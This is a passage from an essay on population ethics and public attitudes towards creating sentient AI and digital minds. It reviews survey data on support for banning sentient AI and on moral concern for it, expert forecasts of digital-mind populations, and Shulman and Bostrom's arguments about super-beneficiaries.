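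### Creating a person against helping one

A direct test would ask people to choose between creating a happy person and giving an equal benefit to someone who already exists. None of the studies described so far isolates that choice. Spears's income choices did not specify who would become poorer to make room for more people, and in the study by Caviola and colleagues, adding a happy person made nobody worse off.

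*Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* includes a thought experiment that comes closer. A health service can either cure an eight-year-old of cancer or pay for embryo testing, so that a child is born who will not develop cancer at that age. According to the article, there are plausibly additional moral reasons to cure the living child, including the duties that parents and doctors already have to her. She is unquestionably an existing person, whereas a fetus may not yet be one. But the embryo testing affects which child is born rather than adding a child, and the researchers did not ask the public about the case.

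Among the surveys, the health-budget experiment by Allanson and Robson comes closest to a direct test, because participants could create a new group instead of improving the health of an existing one. The researchers estimated that most participants maximised total welfare, which suggests that many gave existing people no special priority. But the sample was small, and the experiment did not separately measure how much participants cared whether someone already existed.

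People's views on public funding of fertility treatment do not by themselves supply the missing evidence. A health service that pays for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) helps to create a person with money it could have spent on a patient, but it also helps the would-be parents, who already exist. A taxpayer who gives the child's happiness no weight could still rank IVF above knee surgery because she thinks unwanted childlessness is worse than a bad knee. Another might value the child's life highly but rank IVF lower because he thinks having children is a private matter. To measure how much people value the child's life, a survey would have to vary how long or how happily the child will live while keeping the benefit to the parents the same.

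An experiment can leave parents out of the choice by using an invented world. Suppose a million people live at welfare 0, and we can either raise one of them to +40 or create one new person at +40. Both options add 40 to total welfare and almost the same tiny amount to the average, so neither totalism nor averagism gives a noticeable reason to prefer one. If a clear majority chose to help the existing person, that would suggest that people give priority to those who exist. Researchers could then increase the number of new people. If participants judged creating three people at +40 exactly as good as raising one existing person by 40 points, they would be counting the new people's happiness a third as much.

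However, a person at 0 is badly off, and respondents might help her for that reason, as Chappell suggests about Ann. Starting everyone at +50 reduces this problem, but then raising one person from +50 to +90 increases the average, while creating someone at +40 lowers it. Creating someone at +90 instead would make the two options affect the average equally, but would add 90 to the total rather than 40. No starting level above 0 keeps both the totals and the averages equal, so researchers would need to test several versions and check whether the preference for helping persists in all of them.

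Experiments should also include a person who will be born next year whatever we choose, and who will live at a welfare level of 0 unless we help her. If respondents would rather help this future person than create a newcomer, it matters to them whether someone's existence depends on the choice. If they treat the future person like the newcomer and give priority only to people who are already alive, they prefer present people to future people.

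## What the public says about creating sentient AI

The earlier surveys were mostly about humans, who everyone agrees can feel. A digital mind is one that runs on computer hardware and has its own experiences, and many people doubt that one could exist. Surveys about digital minds therefore measure three attitudes: whether people believe such minds are possible, how much they would care about them once they existed, and whether they approve of creating them. A person's view on one of these doesn't determine their view on the others. For example, someone might want to ban human cloning but still insist that a cloned child deserves the same rights as any other child.

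### Support for a global ban

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has asked about all three attitudes since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) describe the first wave. Respondents read that "robots/AIs" are intelligent entities built by humans, including computer programs and virtual copies of human brains. The survey defined sentience as the capacity to have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

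The survey measured approval of creating such minds by asking how much people agreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." The six-point scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no midpoint, but people could choose "no opinion". *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 2021 and 2023, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports those for 2024, the newest wave.

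| Sample of American adults | Date | People | Support a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main survey | Nov–Dec 2021 | 1,232 | 57.7% |
| Main survey | Apr–May 2023 | 1,169 | 61.5% |
| Supplementary survey | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 69.5% |
| Main survey | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |
| Prolific comparison | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,510 | 57% |

These percentages include people who only "somewhat" agreed and leave out those with no opinion. In 2021, an average of about 15% of respondents chose "no opinion" across this question and two similar ones. If that share holds for this question alone, about 49% of the whole sample supported the ban.

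Chance could explain the rise in support for a ban in the main survey from 2021 to 2023, but probably not the rise of about 8 points from 2021 to 2024. The supplementary survey found more support than the main survey of the same year. It focused on AI safety, risks and regulation, so its other questions may have made people more worried about AI before they considered a ban.

Support for a ban also varied with how people were recruited. For the main 2024 survey, the polling company Ipsos and other panels recruited a sample that closely matched the census. Support was 9 points lower among people recruited through Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific respondents also saw less threat from AI and showed less moral concern for it. They were more liberal and more familiar with AI, but such differences did not reliably explain the gaps. Researchers therefore can't expect to correct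 a Prolific sample just by adjusting for age, politics or experience with AI.

### When people can stay neutral

A survey that offered a middle option found much less support for a ban. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults on Prolific and 582 AI researchers. The questions were about "subjective experience", defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including seeing, hearing, and feeling pleasure and pain. Each respondent rated seven statements about AI systems with this ability, chosen at random from fourteen, and could answer "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know".

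| Statement | Public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban such systems | 31% / 41% | 15% / 66% |
| Governments should discourage their development | 41% / 27% | 24% / 55% |
| Developers should never build them | 41% / 31% | 17% / 59% |
| Developers should actively try to build them | 27% / 46% | 41% / 33% |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience | 59% / 14% | 46% / 25% |

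The missing midpoint in AIMS probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 21% of the public neither agreed nor disagreed with a ban. If they had been forced to choose, support would have been between 34% and 56% of those with an opinion, depending on which way they leaned. AIMS found 57% on the same platform later that year, so the midpoint could account for the whole gap only if nearly all the neutral respondents leaned towards a ban.

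The wording may account for some of the rest. The public was more willing to say that developers should never build these systems than that governments should ban them. A person can disapprove of something without wanting a law against it, or can doubt that a ban would work. The AIMS statement also began with "I support", and some people tend to agree with any statement they read. Dreksler and colleagues included statements on both sides, such as one saying that developers should try to build these systems and one saying that they should try to avoid building them.

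AI researchers were much more favourable to creating such systems, but were still divided. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation didn't reveal that the survey was about subjective experience, which makes it less likely that strong views on the subject influenced who answered.

### Could a digital mind feel?

In the main 2024 AIMS sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% believed that it did not, and 38% were unsure. When asked whether it could ever exist, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were unsure. In 2023, 18.8% had believed that it already existed, according to Anthis and colleagues, so there is no sign that this belief spread between the two waves.

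The other survey asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, or would exist by 2034 or by 2100. The public's median answers were 5%, 30% and 60%, and the researchers' were 1%, 25% and 70%. Dreksler and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings, including Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola's study of scepticism about digital sentience. In this earlier work, people doubt that current systems have experiences but don't rule it out for future ones.

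These answers measure belief, not approval or concern, but doubting that an AI is sentient can make people less concerned about it. The median member of the public would need to be 67% confident that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. That is higher than the 60% chance the median respondent gave to *any* such system existing by 2100. People might become more confident if they met a particular system that seemed to have feelings, but they were unsure whether humans could tell if it did.

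### Would it count as much as a human?

When a survey tells people to assume that an AI can feel, their answers should in principle reflect their concern for it, not their doubt that it can feel. In the 2021 AIMS wave, 74.9% of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48.3% agreed that they deserve to be "included in the moral circle", a phrase the survey did not define. Anthis and colleagues report lower support for legal rights, at 37.7% for sentient AI and 26.8% for all AI.

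A more recent poll found even less support for rights. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), conducted for an American news service, asked registered voters in June 2026 to choose between two views of AI. Of these voters, 77% said that AI should always be a tool controlled by humans, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. As reported, the question did not say that the AI would be sentient. It also offered no middle option, so someone who wanted a law against torturing sentient AI, but not citizenship for it, would probably have chosen "tool". The 11% therefore doesn't show that support for protecting sentient AI has fallen sharply since 2023.

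Dreksler and colleagues also found more public support for protecting an AI than for giving it political rights. They told respondents to assume they were confident that the AI had subjective experience. Of the public, 55% agreed that people should care for such an AI and protect it as they do their pets, and 48% that it should have legal protection from harm. Only 36% wanted it to have some civil and political rights, and 33% wanted it to be free from the control of others. A much larger share, 85%, agreed that it should have a responsibility to treat all other beings well.

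Another question asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. The table shows the share who agreed.

| Group | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Businesses and organisations | 49% | 47% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

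Subjective experience roughly doubled public support for protecting an AI's welfare. But an AI that could feel pain got less than half as much support as animals, and slightly less than businesses. Some respondents may not have accepted that the AI could feel, and others may think a digital mind counts for less even if it can feel.

Answers to a more direct question look more generous, with 49% of the public agreeing that an AI with subjective experience should "be respected and treated the same as other people". Many who agreed may have been thinking of politeness. Agreeing required no sacrifice, and it doesn't show whether someone would save a digital mind or a human if only one could survive.

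People's moral concern also depends on the type of AI. In the 2021 AIMS wave, they showed more concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for some other types, and tended to show more for types they thought were more closely connected to humans. Respondents who picture a chatbot may therefore answer differently from those who picture a digital copy of a human brain.

### Against creating them, but for protecting them

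In 2021, among people with an opinion on each question, 57.7% supported a ban on creating sentient AI and 74.9% thought sentient AIs deserve respect. These shares add up to about 133%, so if the same people lacked an opinion on both questions, at least about 33% of the others must have agreed with both statements. The true overlap could be much larger.

This combination is consistent. Someone may think that we shouldn't create beings we might mistreat, and that if a company creates them anyway, we owe them decent treatment. Conversely, an enthusiast for AI research might oppose any ban and see no reason to protect what the research produces.

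Pauketat and colleagues found that caution about creating sentient AI was not correlated with moral consideration for it in 2021. So knowing that someone favours a ban hardly helps predict whether she would care about a digital mind that already existed. However, they measured caution by averaging answers about three bans, and only one concerned sentient AI. The other two concerned AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids.

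### Why do people want a ban?

Neither AIMS nor Dreksler and colleagues asked people why they favoured or opposed a ban. Both teams say more research is needed on people's motives, but their results offer some clues.

Concern about danger to humans is the best-supported explanation for the public's caution. In AIMS, people who saw AI as more threatening were also more cautious about creating sentient AI. In the other survey, 59% of the public thought that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous to humanity. They may have pictured a machine that resents its treatment or wants to be free, as in many films. But 38% agreed that such systems could behave more morally towards humanity, and only 24% disagreed, so some people seem to expect both greater danger and a greater capacity for moral behaviour.

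The fear may also have little to do with sentience. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news report, describes a September 2026 poll by Public First for Politico in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. In each country, between 45% and 51% of people wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI to reduce the risks. Someone who wants to stop AI from becoming more powerful has a reason to support almost any ban on advanced AI, whether or not it can feel.

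A second possible motive is to prevent suffering. The AIMS questions on caution were partly inspired by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called in 2021 for a moratorium on artificial consciousness because it could lead to artificial suffering. But the answers don't suggest that most supporters share his reason, since the more cautious people did not show more concern for sentient AI. People were also less willing to ban the use of sentient AI for labour without its consent than to ban its creation, although Pauketat and colleagues warn that the word "consent" may have seemed out of place applied to a machine.

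The lack of a correlation doesn't rule out concern about suffering as a motive for wanting a ban. Some supporters might want one because they care a great deal about AI's welfare, and others because they fear AI and care nothing for its welfare. Support for a ban could then be unrelated to concern across the whole sample, even if concern was the main motive for many people.

Disbelief is harder to interpret. About a quarter of the 2024 sample thought that sentient AI could never exist. These people might see no point in a ban, or they might support one because they see no downside. They might also want to stop companies from wasting money on the attempt or claiming to have succeeded. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have seemed irrelevant to this group, and they offered the "no opinion" answer partly for that reason.

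Some people may find artificial minds unnatural. The AIMS questions about AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids might partly measure this feeling, since both involve mixing humans with machines. But people could also oppose hybrids because they think they are dangerous or unfair to everyone else. None of the AIMS questions covered whether creating a sentient machine would be unnatural, or would be wrong even if it harmed nobody.

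It is also unclear whether fear of AI makes people care less about its welfare. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in the second *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* report, suggest there may be a trade-off. Between 2021 and 2023, people came to see AI as more threatening, and support for protecting sentient AI fell slightly, though the fall could be due to chance. Over the same period, concern for animal-like companion robots rose. In the 2024 comparison, the main sample saw more threat from AI than the Prolific sample but also showed more moral concern for it, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off either.

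### Nobody was told that the minds would be happy

The AIMS definition of sentience mentioned both happiness and suffering, and the other survey's definition both pleasure and pain. Neither definition indicated which a digital mind would experience more of. Respondents had to guess how well its life would go, whether it would be safe, and what it would be used for.

One AIMS question came closer to the subject. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AIs had become widespread and judged how important it would be to reduce the overall percentage of unhappy ones. On the whole, they thought it would be important. But the question didn't distinguish between helping existing minds and creating new happy ones, and either could lower the percentage. If 40 of 100 digital minds were unhappy, we could lower the share to 20% by making 20 of the unhappy ones happy, or by creating another 100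 happy minds and leaving the existing ones as they are.

This makes it hard to connect support for a ban with the intuition of neutrality. People might support a ban because they expect companies to create miserable or dangerous digital minds, even if they agree that a happy, harmless one would make the world better. Others might think that digital minds add no value to the world in themselves, but oppose a ban because they want them as doctors and engineers. Caviola and colleagues avoided this problem in their question about adding one person by stating exactly how happy that person would be.

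Researchers could do the same here by telling half of their respondents that the minds would certainly be happy and pose no danger. If support for a ban were much lower in that half, worries about danger and suffering would explain much of the support for a ban. If support were about the same in both halves, people might object to creating digital minds even under ideal conditions, or they might not believe what they were told. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking respondents whether they believed the description.

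## Would people accept very large digital populations?

The polls on sentient AI did not specify how many digital minds there would be or how happy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds that could be both very numerous and very happy. They call a mind a "super-beneficiary" if it turns resources into welfare far more efficiently than any human.

Digital minds could have this advantage for several reasons. Software is easy to copy, so their numbers could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as ours would over centuries. Running a digital mind may become much cheaper than feeding and housing a human. Fast hardware could give it thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Designers could also leave out the boredom and much of the pain that humans feel only because those feelings helped our ancestors reproduce.

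If this is right, a world full of such minds could contain vastly more welfare than ours. But Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise over replacing humans, for example one in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. For a totalist, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans could do very well too, because digital minds would produce so much wealth. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times what humans have today.

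*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the essay conflates the idea that a single digital mind could gain more from resources than any human with the idea that digital minds could outweigh humans by sheer numbers. The difference matters for predicting public opinion. The surveys provide some evidence about large populations, but their happiness scale stops at +100, so they don't measure how people would value one mind with a million times our capacity for happiness.

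### How many minds, and how soon?

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimates were a 40% chance that digital minds would exist by 2040 and a 65% chance that they would exist by 2100. Caviola and Saad then asked the experts how quickly the combined welfare capacity of digital minds would grow, assuming that the first one was a machine-learning system created by 2040.

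| Welfare capacity equal to that of | Median time after the first digital mind | Mean time, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are high because a few experts expected very slow growth. The medians may be too low, because the sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are especially likely or important, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge.

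Welfare capacity is the ability to be benefited or harmed, so a large capacity could mean a great deal of misery. The experts' average forecast for digital minds' overall welfare after ten years was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant roughly neutral. A fifth of them expected it to be negative. Their median estimate was that only 7.5% of digital welfare would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity.

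### Predictions from the surveys about humans

Suppose that eight billion humans live at +40 and 80 billion digital minds join them. The table shows three versions of the digital minds' lives. In the last, 98% of them are happy and 2% suffer.

| Digital minds added | Total welfare (billions of points) | Average | Totalism | Averagism | Strict asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 40 | | | |
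| 80 billion at +70 | 5,920 | about 67 | better | better | neither better nor worse |
| 80 billion at +30 | 2,720 | about 31 | better | worse | neither better nor worse |
| 78.4 billion at +70 and 1.6 billion at -70 | 5,696 | about 65 | better | better | worse |

If people judged digital minds as they judge humans, they would probably approve mildly of adding the first few happy ones. Caviola and colleagues' respondents were only mildly positive about adding one blissful person to ten billion neutral people. Approval might be even weaker for adding a digital mind with a happiness level of +70 to a population of humans at +40, because the difference in happiness is smaller.

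This approval would probably fade as the numbers grew. Respondents slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, and going from eight billion to 88 billion is a proportionally similar increase. Nobody has tested trillions, but Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, at least when they considered each number separately. A person asked only about 80 trillion digital minds might therefore answer much like a person asked only about 80 billion.

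People's judgments would also depend on how happy the newcomers were. Newcomers at a happiness level of +70 would raise both total and average happiness, so only a dislike of large populations would count against adding them. People would probably approve, since they often chose the civilisation with the better average. However, none of the experiments by Caviola and colleagues compared a happy population with one that was both larger and happier.

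We should expect some resistance to adding digital minds at +30, although its strength is hard to predict. They outnumber humans ten to one and lower average happiness by 23%. The closer comparison is the addition of 1,000 people at +50, which lowered the average by 25%. Only respondents who answered quickly showed a clear objection to that addition. Respondents didn't object on average when 1,000 people at +90 joined 1,000 at +100. Like the digital minds, those newcomers were 10 points less happy than the people they joined, but they lowered the average by only 5%.

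People's reaction to the version with some suffering is even harder to predict. It has 49 happy digital minds for each miserable one. That is well above the average ratio of about 3 to 1 that people required to consider a world good, but below the median ratio of 100 to 1 that they required to push a button to create one. To meet the second requirement, the number of miserable minds would have to fall from 1.6 billion to just under 800 million.

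The description may affect people's answers as much as the numbers do. "98% are happy" and "1.6 billion are miserable" can describe the same population, but the first will probably get more support. People who answered in percentages accepted far more suffering than people who typed a number. When populations reached the billions, adding unhappy people also changed ratings more than adding happy people did.

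People would probably judge the creation of digital minds more strictly than a world that contains them. Participants in the magical machine pilot were barely positive about creating even one happy person. Companies would probably create most digital minds (the experts' median estimate was 65%), and people might judge a company's decision more harshly than their own choice to press an imaginary button.

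But there may be no clear decision to create digital minds for people to judge. The experts' median estimate was that people would deliberately create only 37% of digital minds, though many answers were near zero and many near 100%. The rest might arise as by-products of systems built for other purposes. The public would then have to decide how to treat minds that already exist, when it is too late to refuse to create them.

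### Would people judge digital minds as they judge humans?

As Reinstein says, the experiments need follow-up before we can be reasonably confident even about people's intuitions in general. Applying their results to digital minds requires several further assumptions.

#### Can these minds be happy?

The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expected 60% of citizens to believe in digital minds ten years after the first one appears. They also expected the typical citizen to greatly underestimate the minds' combined capacity for welfare.

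Doubt about whether digital minds can feel would not by itself reverse approval, but it would weaken it. A totalist who thinks there is a 60% chance that the minds at +70 can feel would expect them to add 3,360 billion points of welfare instead of 5,600 billion. However, the median American in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues wanted to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. Someone who was 60% confident and applied that rule strictly would give the minds no weight, so even a small harm to humans could lead them to disapprove.

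People may also accept that the minds have experiences but deny that their lives are good. According to Shulman and Bostrom, if welfare means getting what one wants, designers could create minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting someone to press a red button at least once. Many people would hesitate to rate such a life +70. The surveys about humans avoided this problem by describing lives of bliss and joy, which respondents could at least partly imagine from their own experience.

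#### Does each one count as much as a human?

Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. The public does not seem to apply this principle, since far fewer people in the same American survey wanted to protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience than the welfare of humans.

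Giving digital welfare a lower weight matters most when humans must give something up. Suppose creating the 80 billion minds at +70 would lower every human from +40 to +30. Humans would lose 80 billion points and the digital minds would gain 5,600 billion. A totalist who counted digital welfare at a tenth of its value would still easily approve, and would object only if the weight fell below one seventieth. So someone who opposes the change must give digital welfare almost no weight, give priority to existing people, or reject adding up gains and losses in this way.

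Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice, a problem that did not arise in the surveys about human populations. A respondent who thinks that a million identical happy minds are one person may see little point in creating more than one of them.

The minds might also have short lives, because owners might erase an outdated mind and replace it with a more productive one. A steady population of 80 billion could therefore involve trillions of deaths. Someone who sees deletion as killing may reject this population however happy its members are.

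#### Do humans and digital minds form one population?

The prediction about newcomers at +30 depends on people averaging over humans and digital minds together. If they average over each group separately, the human average stays at +40 and this reason for resistance disappears.

Caviola and colleagues' respondents still reacted to the average when the two halves of a civilisation lived too far apart to meet. But everyone in the scenario was human, and the question presented the two halves as one civilisation. People might be more willing to include digital minds in the average if they know them. Shulman and Bostrom note that we may have closer social ties to digital assistants, advisers and administrators than to human strangers on the other side of the world. Regular contact might also make the gap between +40 and +30 more noticeable.

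#### Would they compete with us?

This is probably the least safe assumption. The experiments with civilisations and single additions left out any competition for resources.

Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that governments might introduce if AI takes most jobs. A fund of $80 trillion a year would pay eight billion humans $10,000 each. If 80 billion digital minds received equal shares too, each payment would fall to about $909, which a digital mind might be able to live on but most humans could not. If every adult human and every digital mind could vote, the digital minds would have more than 90% of the votes.

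Society could limit copying, or make anyone who copies herself share her vote with the copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that we would probably accept such rules for humans if we could reproduce as fast as digital minds. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes, which would soon bankrupt any welfare system unless its use were limited.

People might reject even their compromise. Offering humans 0.01% of an enormous economy sounds insulting, although it could make every human far richer. If people focused on proportions, as they did when judging rescues, they might prefer all of a small economy to a tiny share of an enormous one. No study seems to have asked people about this choice.

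### Where the predictions and the polls disagree

The prediction that people would mildly approve of a few happy digital minds does not fit the polls well. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, more members of the public opposed trying to build AI with subjective experience than supported it. In the AIMS survey, most respondents with an opinion supported a global ban on such AI.

The difference between judging worlds and judging actions may explain some of this. If people barely approve of creating a human they know will be happy, a small risk of misery or danger could turn them against creating a digital mind, and the polls didn't rule out either risk.

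The experts gave a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 an average rating of 5.1 on a scale from 1 ("definitely bad") to 7 ("definitely good"). Only eight of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad, although the group leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds to have good lives. Those who favoured a pause said it would give us time to design happier minds and build suitable institutions. One argument against it was that a temporary ban might become permanent, which would be a great loss if the minds' existence would be very good. The AIMS question didn't mention an end date, so some people who supported a ban might also accept digital minds later.

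People could also oppose creating digital minds because they would take those minds' interests seriously. Shulman and Bostrom describe an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar about "posthumans" with a higher moral status or greater potential for welfare than ours. Agar argues that we have a reason not to create such beings, because once they existed we might owe them most of our resources. This reasoning would explain why someone might support both banning sentient AI and respecting any that exists.

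The polls are closer to the experts' forecasts on protection. Ten years after the first digital mind, the median expert expected 50% of citizens to support basic protection from harm and 30% to support civil rights as well. In the 2024 survey, 48% of Americans already supported legal protection and 36% supported some civil and political rights. But respondents were told to assume they were confident that the AI had subjective experience, while the forecasts include citizens who don't believe in digital minds. If 60% believe in them and only believers support protection, about five in six believers would have to support it for the total to reach 50%. So the experts may expect more support among believers than the similar totals suggest.

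The polls can't test the predictions about size or averages, because no respondent was asked to choose between a thousand digital minds and a trillion, or between minds happier than us and minds less happy than us.

### What people would accept and what they should accept

Predicting public opinion accurately would not settle whether creating these minds is right. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar claims of special privilege to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. If digital minds matter as much as we do, widespread indifference to them would be a moral mistake. Public approval could also be mistaken, as it probably was when respondents leaned towards adding miserable people to raise a civilisation's average happiness.

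Shulman and Bostrom also question the strict person-affecting view, which would give us no reason to create happy digital minds. They argue that it would also give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and they therefore expect most people to reject it. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom think that even people who favor spending everything on super-beneficiaries have a reason to keep at least some resources for existing humans, because that view may be wrong.

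Public acceptance still matters in practice, because a compromise that most humans reject may not last. But once the digital minds existed, they would be part of the public too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we might protect humans by creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the arrangement. They also ask whether it is wrong to engineer someone's consent in advance, and compare it to genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions. In the example, digital minds would make up about 91% of the population, so if their designers had made them all approve of the arrangement, a poll would show about 91% support even if every human objected.
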